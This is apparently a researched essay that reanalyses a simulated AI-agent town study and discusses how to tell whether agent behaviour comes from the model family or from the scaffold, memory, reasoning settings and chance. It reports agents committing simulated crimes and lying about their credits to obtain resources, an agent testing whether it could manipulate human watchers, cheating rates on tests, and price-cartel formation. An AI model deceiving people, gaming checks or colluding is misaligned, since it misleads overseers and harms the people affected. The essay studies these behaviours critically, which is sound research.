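| Grok 4.1 Fast | 0 of 10 | 183 | 4.6% | Few proposals, high approval |
| GPT-5-mini | 0 of 10 | 2 | 0.4% | Some proposals, no votes |
| Mixed | 3 of 10 | 352 | 0.04% to 4.2%, depending on the model | Most votes of all, close to 55% in favour |

The survival figures in the press match the paper. The crime totals come from Emergence AI's own post, *EMERGENCE WORLD*, and press reports repeated them, sometimes rounded. The headline of Angelo (2026), *Researchers let AI models run a simulated society. Claude was the safest*, gives Grok 180 crimes. The paper charts the totals for the single-model towns and discusses them in words. For the mixed town, it gives 237 violations, not 352.

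Different definitions may account for some of that gap. The paper defines crimes as successful punches, thefts and arson, while the project page, Emergence AI's *Emergence World*, also lists intimidation. But the 237 crimes include at least one act of intimidation, so the paper doesn't follow its own definition exactly. The paper also attributes 28 arsons to the agent Flora in one place and 56 in another.

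The date of Grok's collapse is uncertain too. According to the paper, everyone in the town died within four days, but its daily table lists new violations by Grok agents on six calendar dates, from 29 March to 3 April. The GPT record ends on the seventh date, which fits the reports that its agents died within a week.

The totals also make Gemini look much worse than Grok, mainly because its town lasted longer. Gemini's agents committed 683 crimes in 15 days and Grok's committed 183 in four, which is about 46 a day in both towns. GPT's total of two crimes is misleadingly low, since its ten agents broke few rules largely because they did very little. If those two crimes make up 0.4% of the town's actions, the agents took only about 500 actions in total.

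### Why two towns died out

Hyland-Wood and colleagues conclude from the logs that the Grok agents apparently died from lack of energy. A punch can't kill in this simulation. Agents die when they run out of energy or when the others vote to remove them, and all ten Gemini agents survived a similar rate of crime. In the researchers' own version of the simulation, agents kept working but stopped recharging, and died with credits left. The researchers saw the same pattern in the original logs.

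The violent Grok town and the quiet GPT town may therefore have failed for much the same reason, which is that their agents neglected a routine task. The fighting could still have contributed by distracting the Grok agents.

The energy deaths also cast doubt on one of the study's examples of lying. In the Grok town, an agent called Mira announced that it was dying and begged for one credit while it held about 15. Akkil and colleagues count this as verified deception. But Mira never recharged, even though it could have, so it may have been confused about how recharging works. In that case, the false message was an error.

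### Lies in the town without crimes

An AI classifier searched all the towns' logs for deception, and the researchers checked its results against the record of credits and votes. The Claude town had the most confirmed cases, at 18, followed by the mixed town with 12, Gemini's with five, Grok's with four and GPT's with none. Typically, a Claude agent that still had credits told several others that it had none and would shut down.

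The count exaggerates the number of separate lies, because one message sent to five agents counts five times. All 29 cases the classifier flagged for Claude came from about six episodes, and 11 of them belonged to experiments in which agents spread false claims to see who would believe them. Grok's agents also had much less time to lie. Gemini's agents had as much time as Claude's, but the classifier was a Gemini model, and Akkil and colleagues acknowledge that it may have missed more cases in Gemini's town.

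Still, the Claude agents were less honest than they were peaceful. The incentives may explain part of this, since an agent that wanted a credit could ask for one and lie about needing it without breaking any rule in its prompt.

### Health or conformity in the Claude town

On their first day, the Claude agents passed twelve measures, including a tax on inactive agents and a rule that research claims must be testable. By the end, they had added 32 articles to the constitution. Akkil and colleagues regard 55% to 85% of votes in favour as healthy and anything higher as rubber-stamping. They nevertheless describe the Claude town, where 98% of votes were in favour, as a "stable deliberative governance regime".

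The Claude agents rarely opposed proposals openly, even allowing for a voting rule that hides some dissent. A proposal passes as soon as six agents besides the proposer support it, so any later opposition is not recorded. If one of the nine possible voters opposed every proposal and they voted in random order, the opponent would vote before the sixth supporter two-thirds of the time. Over 58 proposals, that would produce about 39 votes against, but the Claude agents cast only about seven.

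The agents had also read an instruction not to vote for everything. Their agreement could still be healthy if they argued over drafts and improved them before voting. The logs record comments and changes to proposals, so checking them could settle this. Until someone does, conformity seems the more likely explanation because the laws passed so quickly. Ten agents running on one model also tend to share its blind spots, so their nearly unanimous votes are weak evidence that a law is good.

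The agents in the mixed town disagreed more and cast more votes than the Claude agents did, but seven of the ten still died. They voted to create a new agent called Lux, and the administrator marked the proposal as implemented, but no Lux appeared. Despite the town's disagreements, the survivors believed Lux was coming and spent days preparing for its arrival, and Kade and Lovely published a welcome letter. Akkil and colleagues list an invented Lux among the town's verified misinformation, although the agents could have inferred from the town's own records that it was coming.

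### What the Claude agents did in the mixed town

The paper reports that only one of the mixed town's two Claude agents, Kade, broke any rules, and that it did so three times in 4,122 actions. Emergence AI makes this sound much bigger in its post, where it writes that Claude agents "adopted coercive tactics like intimidation and theft" in the town. It suggests that a safe agent can learn unsafe norms from its peers.

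Flora, which ran on Gemini, had been setting fire to buildings since the fourth day. By the tenth day, it had burned Kade's home twice and the library twice. Kade then threatened Flora once and stole from it twice. Lovely, the other Claude agent, committed no violations. It published statistical research and built a monument of 47 bricks to the agents that had died.

Kade's behaviour looks more like retaliation than a newly learned norm. An agent that had adopted the town's habits would probably have robbed others too, but Kade targeted only the agent that had burned its home. Kade committed no violations in the Claude town, but no agent set fires there, so nobody knows whether it would have reacted the same way. The difference in violation rates alone can't establish a change either. At its mixed-town rate, Kade would have committed about 1.3 violations over its 1,826 actions in the Claude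 town, with roughly a one in four chance of committing none.

The episode does show that an agent may have a clean record only because nothing provoked it. This matters when deploying an agent among others that its operator doesn't control, but it is a much weaker finding than contagion.

### Why Grok's rate fell tenfold

The largest change was in the other direction. Grok agents broke rules far less often in the mixed town than among themselves:

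| Model version | Characters in the mixed town | Violations there | Rate there | Rate in its own town |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | Anchor, Flora, Mira | 219 | 4.2% | 5.3% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | Anvil, Blackbox, Genome | 10 | 0.4% | 4.6% |
| GPT-5-mini | Horizon, Spark | 5 | 0.5% | 0.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Kade, Lovely | 3 | 0.04% | 0% |

Akkil and colleagues suggest that a law-abiding majority restrained the Grok agents, but they also write that the Claude agents in the same town lived among a "high-violation majority". The first description fits the figures better, since Flora and Mira committed 216 of the 237 violations and the other eight agents committed 21. Still, a law-abiding majority could lower the Grok agents' violation rate without changing how any of them was inclined to act.

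In the Grok town, violence spread through retaliation. Blackbox punched Anchor, Anchor punched back within the same minute, and about an hour later Flora was stealing from Anchor. If a Grok agent hit back nine times out of ten and other models never did, each unprovoked punch in an all-Grok town would lead to ten punches on average, including the first (1/(1 − 0.9)). In the mixed town, a Grok agent picking a target at random would hit another Grok agent only two times in nine, so the average would fall to three (7/9 × 1 + 2/9 × 10), a 70% drop with no change in the Grok agents' temperament.

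The roles may explain some of the rest. The Grok town's average includes Anchor, whose instructions call for conflict, but in the mixed town Anchor ran on Gemini. In one of Hyland-Wood and colleagues' experiments with Grok agents, Anchor committed 827 of 917 crimes. If each agent took the same number of actions, the other nine broke rules at about a ninth of the average rate for all ten. Moving Anchor to another model could then explain nearly all of a tenfold fall.

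Crime in the original Grok town was less concentrated, though. Five agents broke rules on the first day, and Kade, running on Grok, broke them in 3.6% of its actions over the run. Removing Anchor therefore can't explain the whole drop.

### What this means for calling rule-breaking a trait

The role doesn't determine the behaviour by itself either. Anchor's role encouraged violence more than any other, but in the Claude town Anchor had the same instructions and wrote the law on testable claims. In the mixed town, Anchor ran on Gemini and committed three violations, while Flora and Mira, which ran on the same model, committed 114 and 102. The three agents' violation rates ranged from 0.6% to 7.8%, so describing Gemini agents in general as violent would not fit Anchor.

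A rate of rule-breaking therefore describes a model version in a particular role among particular neighbours. Gemini had the highest rate and Claude the lowest in both the single-model and mixed towns, but Grok's relative position changed. It seemed nearly as prone to rule-breaking as Gemini in its own town, and was about level with GPT in the mixed town. An operator who had read only the single-model results would have had good reason to keep Grok out of a mixed group, though that decision might have been wrong.

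Even the stable part is based on one mixed town in which each model had only two or three roles. Claude played a gambler and a historian, while Gemini played Flora, whose instructions include destabilising rivals, and Mira, whose instructions include engineering encounters between agents. Rerunning the town with the roles swapped between models would show how much of the difference is due to the model rather than the role.

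### How much one run can tell

Akkil and colleagues write that they ran each town several times and that its general character stayed the same while the exact numbers varied. They published figures from one "representative" run per town, but don't report how many runs they did, how much the numbers varied or how they chose that run. They make no statistical claim about which model is better.

Results could vary greatly between runs with the same rules. The version that Hyland-Wood and colleagues published in November 2026 had ten agents and the original roles, but it had only 39 tools and ran for only two or three simulated days. All its agents used a non-reasoning version of Grok 4.20, because xAI had retired the original model. Three runs with identical rules and no enforcement produced between 0 and 33 crimes and left between two and seven agents alive. In a later experiment, the number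 of crimes ranged from 2 to 123 across five runs with the same rules.

Their results don't independently confirm that Grok towns turn violent, because they adjusted the simulation until it resembled the original. In their first two trial runs, every agent died for lack of energy, so they added paid work. They used only Grok, so they didn't test the comparison between families or the mixed town. But their figures show that a single total such as 183 is a poor guide to what the next run would produce. The contrast between Claude's zero and Gemini's hundreds is more believable, provided it did recur in every run.

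### Whether the agents were playing a game

Hyland-Wood and colleagues treat the crimes in their version as "moves in a game" rather than as a failure of the model. The original prompt also reads like a game. It gives each agent a character, needs to maintain, and secrets to uncover, and the arson tool's description reserves arson for a character "driven to destruction, revenge, or chaos". A model that burns a building under these instructions may be following the conventions of a game.

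The same doubt applies to the study's strangest episodes. Emergence AI says Mira tested whether its public posts could manipulate the humans watching, but Mira's role is to run social experiments. Mira also cast the deciding vote for its own removal from the town, which the company called the "first recorded instance of an AI agent choosing to self-terminate", according to Verdict. The vote ended a character's part in a simulation, so it's weak evidence about how the model would respond to a real shutdown.

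However, playing along can't explain the differences between towns, since the Claude agents had the same prompt and never used the criminal tools in their own town. They may have taken the prohibitions more seriously or suspected that their conduct was being tested. The prompt also told every agent which model powered it, which may have encouraged some to act as they thought that model should.

The first punches in the Grok town came within hours of the start. That is too early to fit the researchers' view, reported in Live Science's *AI agents resorted to crime and self-destruction to survive* (September 2026), that the models turned to crime because they had ample time to develop distinct personalities. The paper itself presents its observations as illustrations, not as causal claims about the models.

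### The companies' interests and the next season

Emergence AI builds autonomous agents for businesses and systems to coordinate them, according to Verdict. In its post, the company concludes that training alone can't reliably constrain agents and that formally verified safety systems must become a foundation of future AI. It has an interest in that conclusion because it sells the software around models, and dramatic events in its simulated towns also bring it publicity. But it also published the evidence against its own account of the Claude agents, including the details of Kade's three violations.

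The main outside study has a similar conflict of interest. Hyland-Wood and colleagues recommend a system for enforcing rules between agents that they designed themselves, and they chose Grok because it had produced the most violent town. They registered their plans in advance and published all their runs. They asked Emergence AI for the original simulation software on 30 October 2026 but had no answer when they finished the paper a month later. Without that software, outsiders can reanalyse the logs but can't rerun the towns.

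Emergence AI has announced a second season, in which GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.7, the reasoning version of Grok 4.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro will each have a town, and there will be another mixed town. These models are closer in rank to one another than the first four were, and Grok will be able to reason before it acts. If the new Grok town stays peaceful, the violence in the first may have been due more to a cheap model acting without reasoning than to the Grok family.

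## Deciding whether a difference belongs to the model family

In the simulated towns, Grok 4.1 Fast and Claude Sonnet 4.6 differed in more than their developers. Grok was probably the cheaper model, it didn't reason before acting, and in the mixed town it played different characters from Claude. Each of these is a confound, a factor that varies along with the model and could itself produce the observed difference. Nearly every comparison of long-running agents has several confounds.

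It makes sense to start with the explanations that are easiest to check. An observer can find some by reading the agents' configuration, while others require searching the logs or doing new runs.

| Rival explanation | What to ask |
|---|---|
| Scaffold and tool format | Did both models use the same software, and did their tool calls work? |
| Model-specific instructions | Does either prompt contain extra rules? |
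| Interface | Did both agents see a screen, or did one only type commands? |
| Accumulated memory | Would a fresh copy behave the same way? |
| Companions | Who else was in the group, and what had they been saying? |
| Task | Did both agents have the same goal, obstacles and audience? |
| Reasoning effort | How much was each model set to think? |
| Chance | How many runs were there, and how many behaviours did someone compare? |
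| Visibility of reasoning | Can outsiders read both models' thoughts in the same form? |

### How much of an agent's ability comes from its scaffold

A leaderboard usually gives one score per agent, which mixes the model's contribution with the scaffold's. In *Model or Scaffold?*, Bulut (2026) tried to separate the two using 166 public runs on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 programming problems. Across all the runs, the model accounted for 53% of the variation in ability, the scaffold for 38% and the particular pairing for 9%. This split is unreliable because 93 of the 111 models appeared in only one scaffold. In the 35 runs where ten models and ten scaffolds overlapped, the shares were 81% for the model, 14% for the scaffold and 5% for the pairing. Terminal-Bench 2.0, another set of computer tasks, gave a similar result.

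The share of the difference that comes from the models depends on how varied the models are, so the 81% figure doesn't necessarily apply to any two current agents. This leaderboard covers three years of rapid progress, with agents that solved from 0.4% to 79% of the problems. If the ten overlapping models had been half as far apart in ability, their variance would have been a quarter as large, and their share would have fallen to about 52%. Rival models released in the same month are probably even closer in ability than that.

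Gundlach, Brown and colleagues came to nearly the opposite conclusion. After accounting for cost and for differences between benchmarks, they found that the scaffold explained more of the variation in performance than the model did. But most scaffolds in their data were used on only one benchmark, which makes the scaffold's effect hard to separate from the benchmark's. The data came from a leaderboard that Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2025), in *Holistic Agent Leaderboard*, had started with 21,730 trials of nine models.

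The two analyses disagree about the average effect of scaffolds, but a scaffold that helps one model and hurts another is a bigger problem for family comparisons. On a web-browsing benchmark in the leaderboard, Claude models did better in a scaffold called BrowserUse, and OpenAI models did better in one called SeeAct. Nadgir, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Life After Benchmark Saturation*, found an even larger effect on 39 tasks that involved reproducing the results of scientific papers:

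| Scaffold | Claude Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|
| The developer's own (Claude Code or Codex CLI) | 92.3% | 94.9% |
| OpenCode | 82.1% | 84.6% |
| CORE-Agent | 100% | 51.3% |

Someone who had tested both models only in CORE-Agent would have reported that Claude was almost twice as good. In the other scaffolds, GPT-5.4 was slightly ahead, by a margin too small to mean anything. (The reasoning settings also varied between some of these runs, so the scaffold may not account for every point.)

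*Scaffold Effects on GAIA* (Starace, 2026) tested five models in three scaffolds on questions that require searching the web and reading files. On the harder questions, a scaffold that divided the work between a planner, an actor and a rater beat the simplest one, but only for the three Claude models. Starace attributes this difference to the model family. However, the study included only one Gemini model and one GPT model, so the result may reflect those two versions more than their families.

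The same experiment shows why tool errors belong at the top of the list. A software fault ruined many of the Claude models' attempts in two of the scaffolds but didn't affect the Gemini and GPT models. On the harder questions, the gap between Claude Opus 4.7's best and worst scaffolds was 14 points when Starace counted those attempts as failures and 28 points without them.

Averages can hide how a scaffold affects individual models. *Safety Under Scaffolding* (2026) tested six models and found that the scaffold explained only 0.5% of the variation in safety results. But on the same sycophancy questions, a scaffold that splits a job into pieces and merges the answers lowered Claude Opus 4.6's safety score by 16.8 points and raised Llama 4's by 18.8.

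### Habits that come with the scaffold

Most of these studies measure whether agents succeed rather than habits such as giving up and looping. Nadgir and colleagues also sorted 56 failures by cause. In seven of them, all in OpenCode or CORE-Agent, the agent gave up without an answer. Eight of the 14 failures in which an agent ran out of time while repeating failed fixes happened in OpenCode. The same models gave up in some scaffolds and not in others, although the developers' own scaffolds had few failures of any kind.

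*Same Signal, Different Semantics* (2026) compared the behaviour of software agents more broadly. The scaffold explained more of the variation than the model in 44 of 63 comparisons, but in long, exploratory work the model mattered more in 12 of 18. The work of long-running agents in the Village probably resembles that kind most, which mildly supports attributing their habits to the models. However, the Village's goals are much less clear than those of a software task.

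A scaffold can also change an agent's habits without changing how much it gets done. METR's *Measuring time horizon using Claude Code and Codex* (2026) compared scaffolds by the length of task a model can complete about half the time, based on how long the task takes a person. METR resampled its results many times to see how often one scaffold came out ahead. With Claude Opus 4.5, Claude Code beat a simple loop in 50.7% of the samples, and with GPT-5, Codex beat METR's usual scaffold in 14.5%. Neither difference is statistically significant.

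METR noticed odd behaviour in both developers' own scaffolds, Codex and Claude Code. At the end of many Codex runs, GPT-5 offered further help even though there was no user. Claude Code prompts the model to keep a to-do list, and in one run Opus 4.5 realised at the last of four steps that its solution was poor but submitted it anyway. Because the scaffold prompted the model to keep the list, finishing it despite a poor solution may not be a habit of Claude models.

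The AI Village checked for scaffold effects by running a second Claude Opus 4.5 in a scaffold based on Claude Code. Binksmith noticed no major difference between the two agents in four months, so the Village scaffold probably wasn't holding this model back badly. This is much weaker evidence about Gemini, whose trouble with clicking might have mattered less in a scaffold built around typed commands. The second Opus also had its own memory, so if the two agents had differed, either the scaffold or the memory could have been the cause.

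### Extra instructions and missing screens

The Village's Gemini agents have extra instructions to look up an item's coordinates with a tool before clicking on it and never to use more than one tool in a single reply. These rules were added in response to repeated mistakes, so they are evidence of a difference between the models, but they also complicate later comparisons. If a new Gemini model rarely misclicks, the cause could be an improvement in the model or the instruction to look up coordinates.

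The same instructions can also affect models differently. Kapoor and colleagues describe a benchmark with instructions not to guess. Claude Opus 4.1 sometimes withheld an answer even after finding the right information, because it wasn't sure the information was enough. It might have seemed less cautious under a different prompt.

Gemini 2.5 Pro came to believe that buttons had been sabotaged. DeepSeek-V3.2 never did, but this is poor evidence that it has a calmer character, because it has no screen in the Village and can't misclick. Binksmith adds that DeepSeek sometimes has to ask other agents to do graphical tasks for it. AI Digest counts requests when it measures which agents direct others, so part of DeepSeek's reputation for bossiness may come from its interface.

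Technical differences can also look like personality in the chat. In a count of the Village's first 24 weeks, GPT-4.1 was the most talkative agent apart from o4-mini, which took part for only two hours. In *The AI Village in Numbers*, Tekofsky attributes this mostly to the speed of the developers' servers and to the scaffold, not to any decision by the models. An agent whose server answers twice as fast gets about twice as many turns in an hour, so rates per turn would be fairer than rates per hour.

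Even a version name doesn't always refer to the same model. Kapoor and colleagues found that some providers replaced a model without notice and kept its name, and that a reseller could supply compressed copies of a model under its usual name. An observer should record the provider and the date along with the version.

### Memory and the agent's own history

The Village has only one copy of nearly every model, so an accident in an agent's memory can look like a trait of the model. For example, during the 2026 charity fundraiser, Gemini 3.1 Pro's memory contained a long list of discussion threads that it had to avoid to prevent "context collapse within the simulation". This resembles a further development of Gemini 2.5 Pro's paranoia.

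Tekofsky traced the list back to a sensible note. The agent had seen other agents having circular conversations on social media and had written a note to stay out of those threads. When it later compressed its memory, it turned the note into a warning about its sanity.

Memory explains how the belief lasted, but Gemini wrote the dramatic version itself, so the model could still be partly responsible. Researchers could test this by asking several models to compress the original note. If only Gemini models added the danger, that would be evidence of a family habit. If Claude and GPT models added it about as often, the Gemini agent's version would be due to chance rather than its model family.

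*OpenLife* (Masumori, Doi and colleagues, 2026) measured how agents grow apart over time. It ran six agents on the open internet for about twelve weeks, with no assigned task except to keep themselves going on a limited budget. Two ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6, two on Gemini 3.1 Pro, one on GPT-5.4 and one on Gemma 4 26B, a smaller open model from Google. Each agent wrote files about who it was and how it should act, and the scaffold put these files into every new session.

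The researchers converted the agents' texts into points in space, with texts similar in content close together, and then calculated a silhouette score. For each text, a is the average distance to the same agent's other texts, and b is the average distance to the texts of the nearest other agent. The score is (b − a) divided by the larger of a and b. For example, if a is 0.4 and b is 0.5, the score is 0.2. A score near zero means the agents' texts are mixed together.

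The score for texts that the agents wrote on their own initiative was near zero in early April, peaked in mid-May and then settled well above its starting level. The score for their chat with one another stayed near zero throughout, so an observer who read only the chat would have missed the differences. Much of the evidence from the Village comes from a group chat, so similar differences there could go unnoticed.

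If the underlying models had been the main cause, the agents would probably have differed from the start. Their differences grew gradually, which fits accumulated memory better. The two Claude agents also developed very different interests. One, sami, wrote essays and published a book, while the other, uro, composed more than a thousand pieces of music.

But the researchers changed the system during the same weeks. In late April they removed an instruction that told agents not to pursue goals of their own, and began describing them as "artificial life, living in the real world". Masumori and colleagues acknowledge that they can't cleanly separate the effect of this change from what emerged by itself. The score also reflects what the agents wrote about, which isn't quite the same as personality. And because the score treats all six agents alike, it can't show whether sami was closer to uro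 than to the Gemini agents. The same data could be used to check this, which would directly test whether the model still matters after months of separate experience.

### Companions, tasks and two fundraisers

Grok 4.1 Fast's rule-breaking fell tenfold in the mixed town, which suggests that the other agents present may change an agent's behavior as much as a new model version does. The task can matter just as much, and tasks with the same name may differ.

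The drop in donations between the Village's two charity fundraisers, from about $2,000 in 2025 to $510 in 2026, for example, doesn't by itself show that the models had become worse. The newer agents had lost much of the human audience that gave most of the money in 2025, and they still made several websites, a quiz and a promotional video.

The previous week's goal also had an effect. The agents had just spent a week meeting AI agents from outside the Village, and they carried on in the same way, sending most of their fundraising appeals to other AIs. A group that had spent that week writing to journalists might have approached the fundraiser differently. Researchers who compare agents on a series of goals should therefore vary the order.

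In the fundraisers, differences in how many Twitter followers agents gained may have depended more on the year than on the model family. Claude Sonnet 3.7 gained hundreds of followers in 2025, whereas GPT-5.4 struggled to reach ten in 2026. Tekofsky takes this as a sign that Claude Sonnet models are good at social media and GPT models aren't, but the rules and the level of public interest also differed between the two years. When Claude Sonnet 4.5 later spent more than four months trying to gain followers, it added only 64.

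### Reasoning effort

Developers let users choose how much a model reasons before it acts, and this setting can change behaviour considerably. *Interpreting Coding Agents Through Their Behavioral Trajectories* (2026) reports that, in the same scaffold, GPT-5.5 took an average of 24.2 actions per task at medium effort and 43.4 at the highest setting tested. Claude Opus 4.8 went from 31.3 at low effort to 54.4 at the highest setting. An observer who didn't know the settings could easily mistake such a difference for a difference in persistence.

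Raising a model's effort setting doesn't reliably improve its results. In 21 of 36 comparisons on Kapoor and colleagues' leaderboard, accuracy stayed the same or fell when effort was raised. Claude Opus 4.8 also did poorly on Vending-Bench at its maximum effort setting.

It's hard to match the settings across developers because "high" is only a label, and OpenAI doesn't publish how many tokens that setting allows. It's better to test each model at several settings and see whether the difference between the families holds at all of them.

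### Testing the cartel counts

Small samples can differ by chance, so it is worth calculating how likely that is. In Andon Labs' internal business simulations, Claude Fable 5 formed price cartels in 9 of 12 runs and Claude Opus 4.8 in 4 of 12. Fisher's exact test shows how likely a gap at least this large would be if the model version had no effect.

Of the 24 runs, 13 had a cartel. If the version didn't matter, every set of 13 runs would be equally likely to be the ones with cartels. There are 2,496,144 such sets. In 124,224 of them, Fable 5 has nine or more of the cartels. In another 124,224 it has four or fewer, which would be an equally large difference in the other direction. Together these make up 9.95% of the sets, so the two-sided p-value is about 0.10.

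A result of 9 of 12 runs against 4 of 12 isn't enough to establish a difference between the versions at the usual 0.05 threshold, but it isn't evidence that they behave alike either. The same proportions in twice as many runs, 18 of 24 against 8 of 24, would give a p-value of about 0.008. If the true rates are 75% and 33%, researchers would need about 26 runs per version to have an 80% chance of getting a p-value below 0.05.

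Both versions are Claude models, so even a tiny p-value would show only that two versions from the same developer differ. It wouldn't be evidence of a trait of the Claude family, and it would make it harder to describe either version as typical.

Someone who looks at many behaviours and reports the striking ones may also be reporting luck. In the Village count, OpenAI models came top for cheerfulness, vocabulary and formality. Tekofsky points out that six of the 12 models were from OpenAI, so OpenAI models would come top on any three measures by luck 12.5% of the time (½ × ½ × ½). That calculation assumes the three measures were chosen beforehand. If an observer compares ten unrelated measures, OpenAI models would come top on at least three by luck about 95% of the time.

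### When one model's thoughts are easier to read

Developers reveal different amounts of their models' reasoning, and a summariser may have rewritten some of Gemini's reasoning in the Village. This can make models look different when they behave the same way. Suppose two models each lie in 10% of their emails and always plan the lie in their reasoning. If outsiders can see the plan for 80% of one model's lies and 20% of the other's, they will count deliberate lies in 8% of the first model's emails and 2% of the second's.

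The simplest remedy is to compare agents only on their messages, files and actions, which are available for every agent. This excludes some of the most interesting evidence, such as a stated intention to deceive, but that evidence can still help explain a difference already found in the actions.

### A simple variance model

The explanations can be combined in one equation:

behaviour = average + family + version + scaffold + interaction + companions + noise

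Behaviour could be, for instance, the share of false claims in an agent's reports. The family term is how far the developer's models are from the overall average, and the version term is how far one release is from its own family's average. The interaction term covers cases where a particular model and scaffold work unusually badly together, like GPT-5.4 in CORE-Agent. Noise includes luck, coding mistakes and chance events that an agent has recorded in its memory.

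The equation shows which effects a given set of data can't separate. With only one instance per version, as in the Village, we can't separate the effects of the version from those of that instance's history. The study of Grok, Claude, Gemini and GPT towns had only one version from each family, so it couldn't have separated family traits from version traits, however many times it ran the towns.

A behavior is a useful family trait only if it varies more between families than between versions of the same family. If the two variations are equal, the developer accounts for half of the variation across all versions. If the variation between families is much smaller, the families may still differ on average, but knowing the developer will not help much in predicting how the next release behaves.

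For example, Gray Swan's cheating rates from December 2026, quoted earlier, were 0.8% and 1.1% for OpenAI models, 4.1%, 4.1% and 14.1% for Anthropic models, and 8.0%, 18.6% and 62.8% for Google models. An analysis of variance divides the variation between the family averages, adjusted for the number of versions, by the variation within families. For these rates, the ratio is 1.7, and chance alone would produce one at least that large about 27% of the time. The three Google models differ so much from one another that the family averages are weak evidence of a difference between families.

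The answer changes if the same rates are converted to log-odds, a scale on which a rise from 1% to 2% counts about as much as one from 33% to 50%. The ratio is then 6.4, which chance would produce only about 4% of the time. Both scales are valid. Percentage points are closer to what an operator cares about, because they show how many jobs go badly, while log-odds may be closer to a model's underlying tendency. *AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically* (2026) reports a similar problem in dividing agents' success between model and scaffold. The split depended on the researchers' assumptions, so they compared eight versions of their statistical model and chose the one that predicted best.

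Gray Swan published more rates than these eight, so the calculation illustrates the method but doesn't settle the question. The two OpenAI models are also both from the GPT-6.2 generation and probably share much of their training. Their similarity is therefore weak evidence about GPT models in general, especially since older GPT models cheated more than Claude models in the British institute's tests.

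### A study that could settle the question

A feasible study could test three versions from each of three model families, each from a different generation, with release dates matched across developers. Each version would run in two scaffolds, with six fresh instances in each, for a total of 108 runs. One simulated year of Vending-Bench costs between about $100 and $800 in fees, depending on the model. At an average of $400 per run, the study would cost about $43,000, close to the roughly $40,000 that Kapoor and colleagues spent on their leaderboard.

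For the same total number of runs, testing several versions gives a more precise estimate of a family's average than testing one. Suppose that versions within a family typically differ from the family average by 10 points, and that single runs of one version vary by 20. With 36 runs of one version, the estimate of the family's average has a standard error of about 10.5 points (√(10² + 20²/36)). With 12 runs of each of three versions, it falls to about 6.7 (√(10²/3 + 20²/36)). Adding more runs of a single version can never bring the standard error below 10 points.

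The same reasoning applies to scaffolds. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (Hardy, Azam and colleagues, 2026) measured the reliability of rankings on a scale from 0 to 1. Rankings of complete agents, meaning a model with its scaffold, scored at least 0.94 on all nine benchmarks. Rankings of the models alone scored between 0.15 and 0.84. Even an unlimited number of similar tasks would have raised those scores by at most about 0.10, because the tests covered too few scaffolds. A comparison of models therefore needs at least two scaffolds, and a third would probably help more than extra runs.

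To test whether memory causes the difference, the researchers could stop some agents halfway and swap their notes, so that a Gemini agent continues with a Claude agent's memory and a Claude agent with a Gemini agent's. Other agents would keep their own notes or start again with none. If complaints about broken tools appeared in whichever agents received the Gemini notes, the cause would be memory. If Gemini agents started complaining again despite receiving cheerful notes, the model would be the better explanation. A control group should receive notes from another instance of the same version, since any agent might behave oddly when it reads about a past that doesn't match its own habits.

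Researchers need a separate stage with teams to test how teammates affect an agent's behaviour. Nine versions can form twelve teams of three so that every version works with every other exactly once. Each version then appears in four teams, and the researchers can see whether its behaviour changes with its teammates. They should repeat the whole set several times, because a single meeting between two agents is weak evidence.

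The raters who classify the behaviour shouldn't know which model produced each log. The researchers would remove model names and reasoning from the logs, and two raters would judge each case independently. Raters who know the models may still recognise their style. The researchers could ask raters to guess the model family after each log, then check whether correct guesses went with harsher judgements.

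Finally, the researchers should publish their definitions and criteria before the first run. They might define giving up as 30 minutes without a useful action while work remains, and agree to call a habit a family trait only if the differences between families exceed those between versions in both scaffolds. They should also choose a scale in advance, because the choice of scale greatly changed the result for the cheating rates. They could then predict how each developer's next model will behave and test the prediction when the model is released. A useful family label should predict the new model's behaviour better than the average across all families does.
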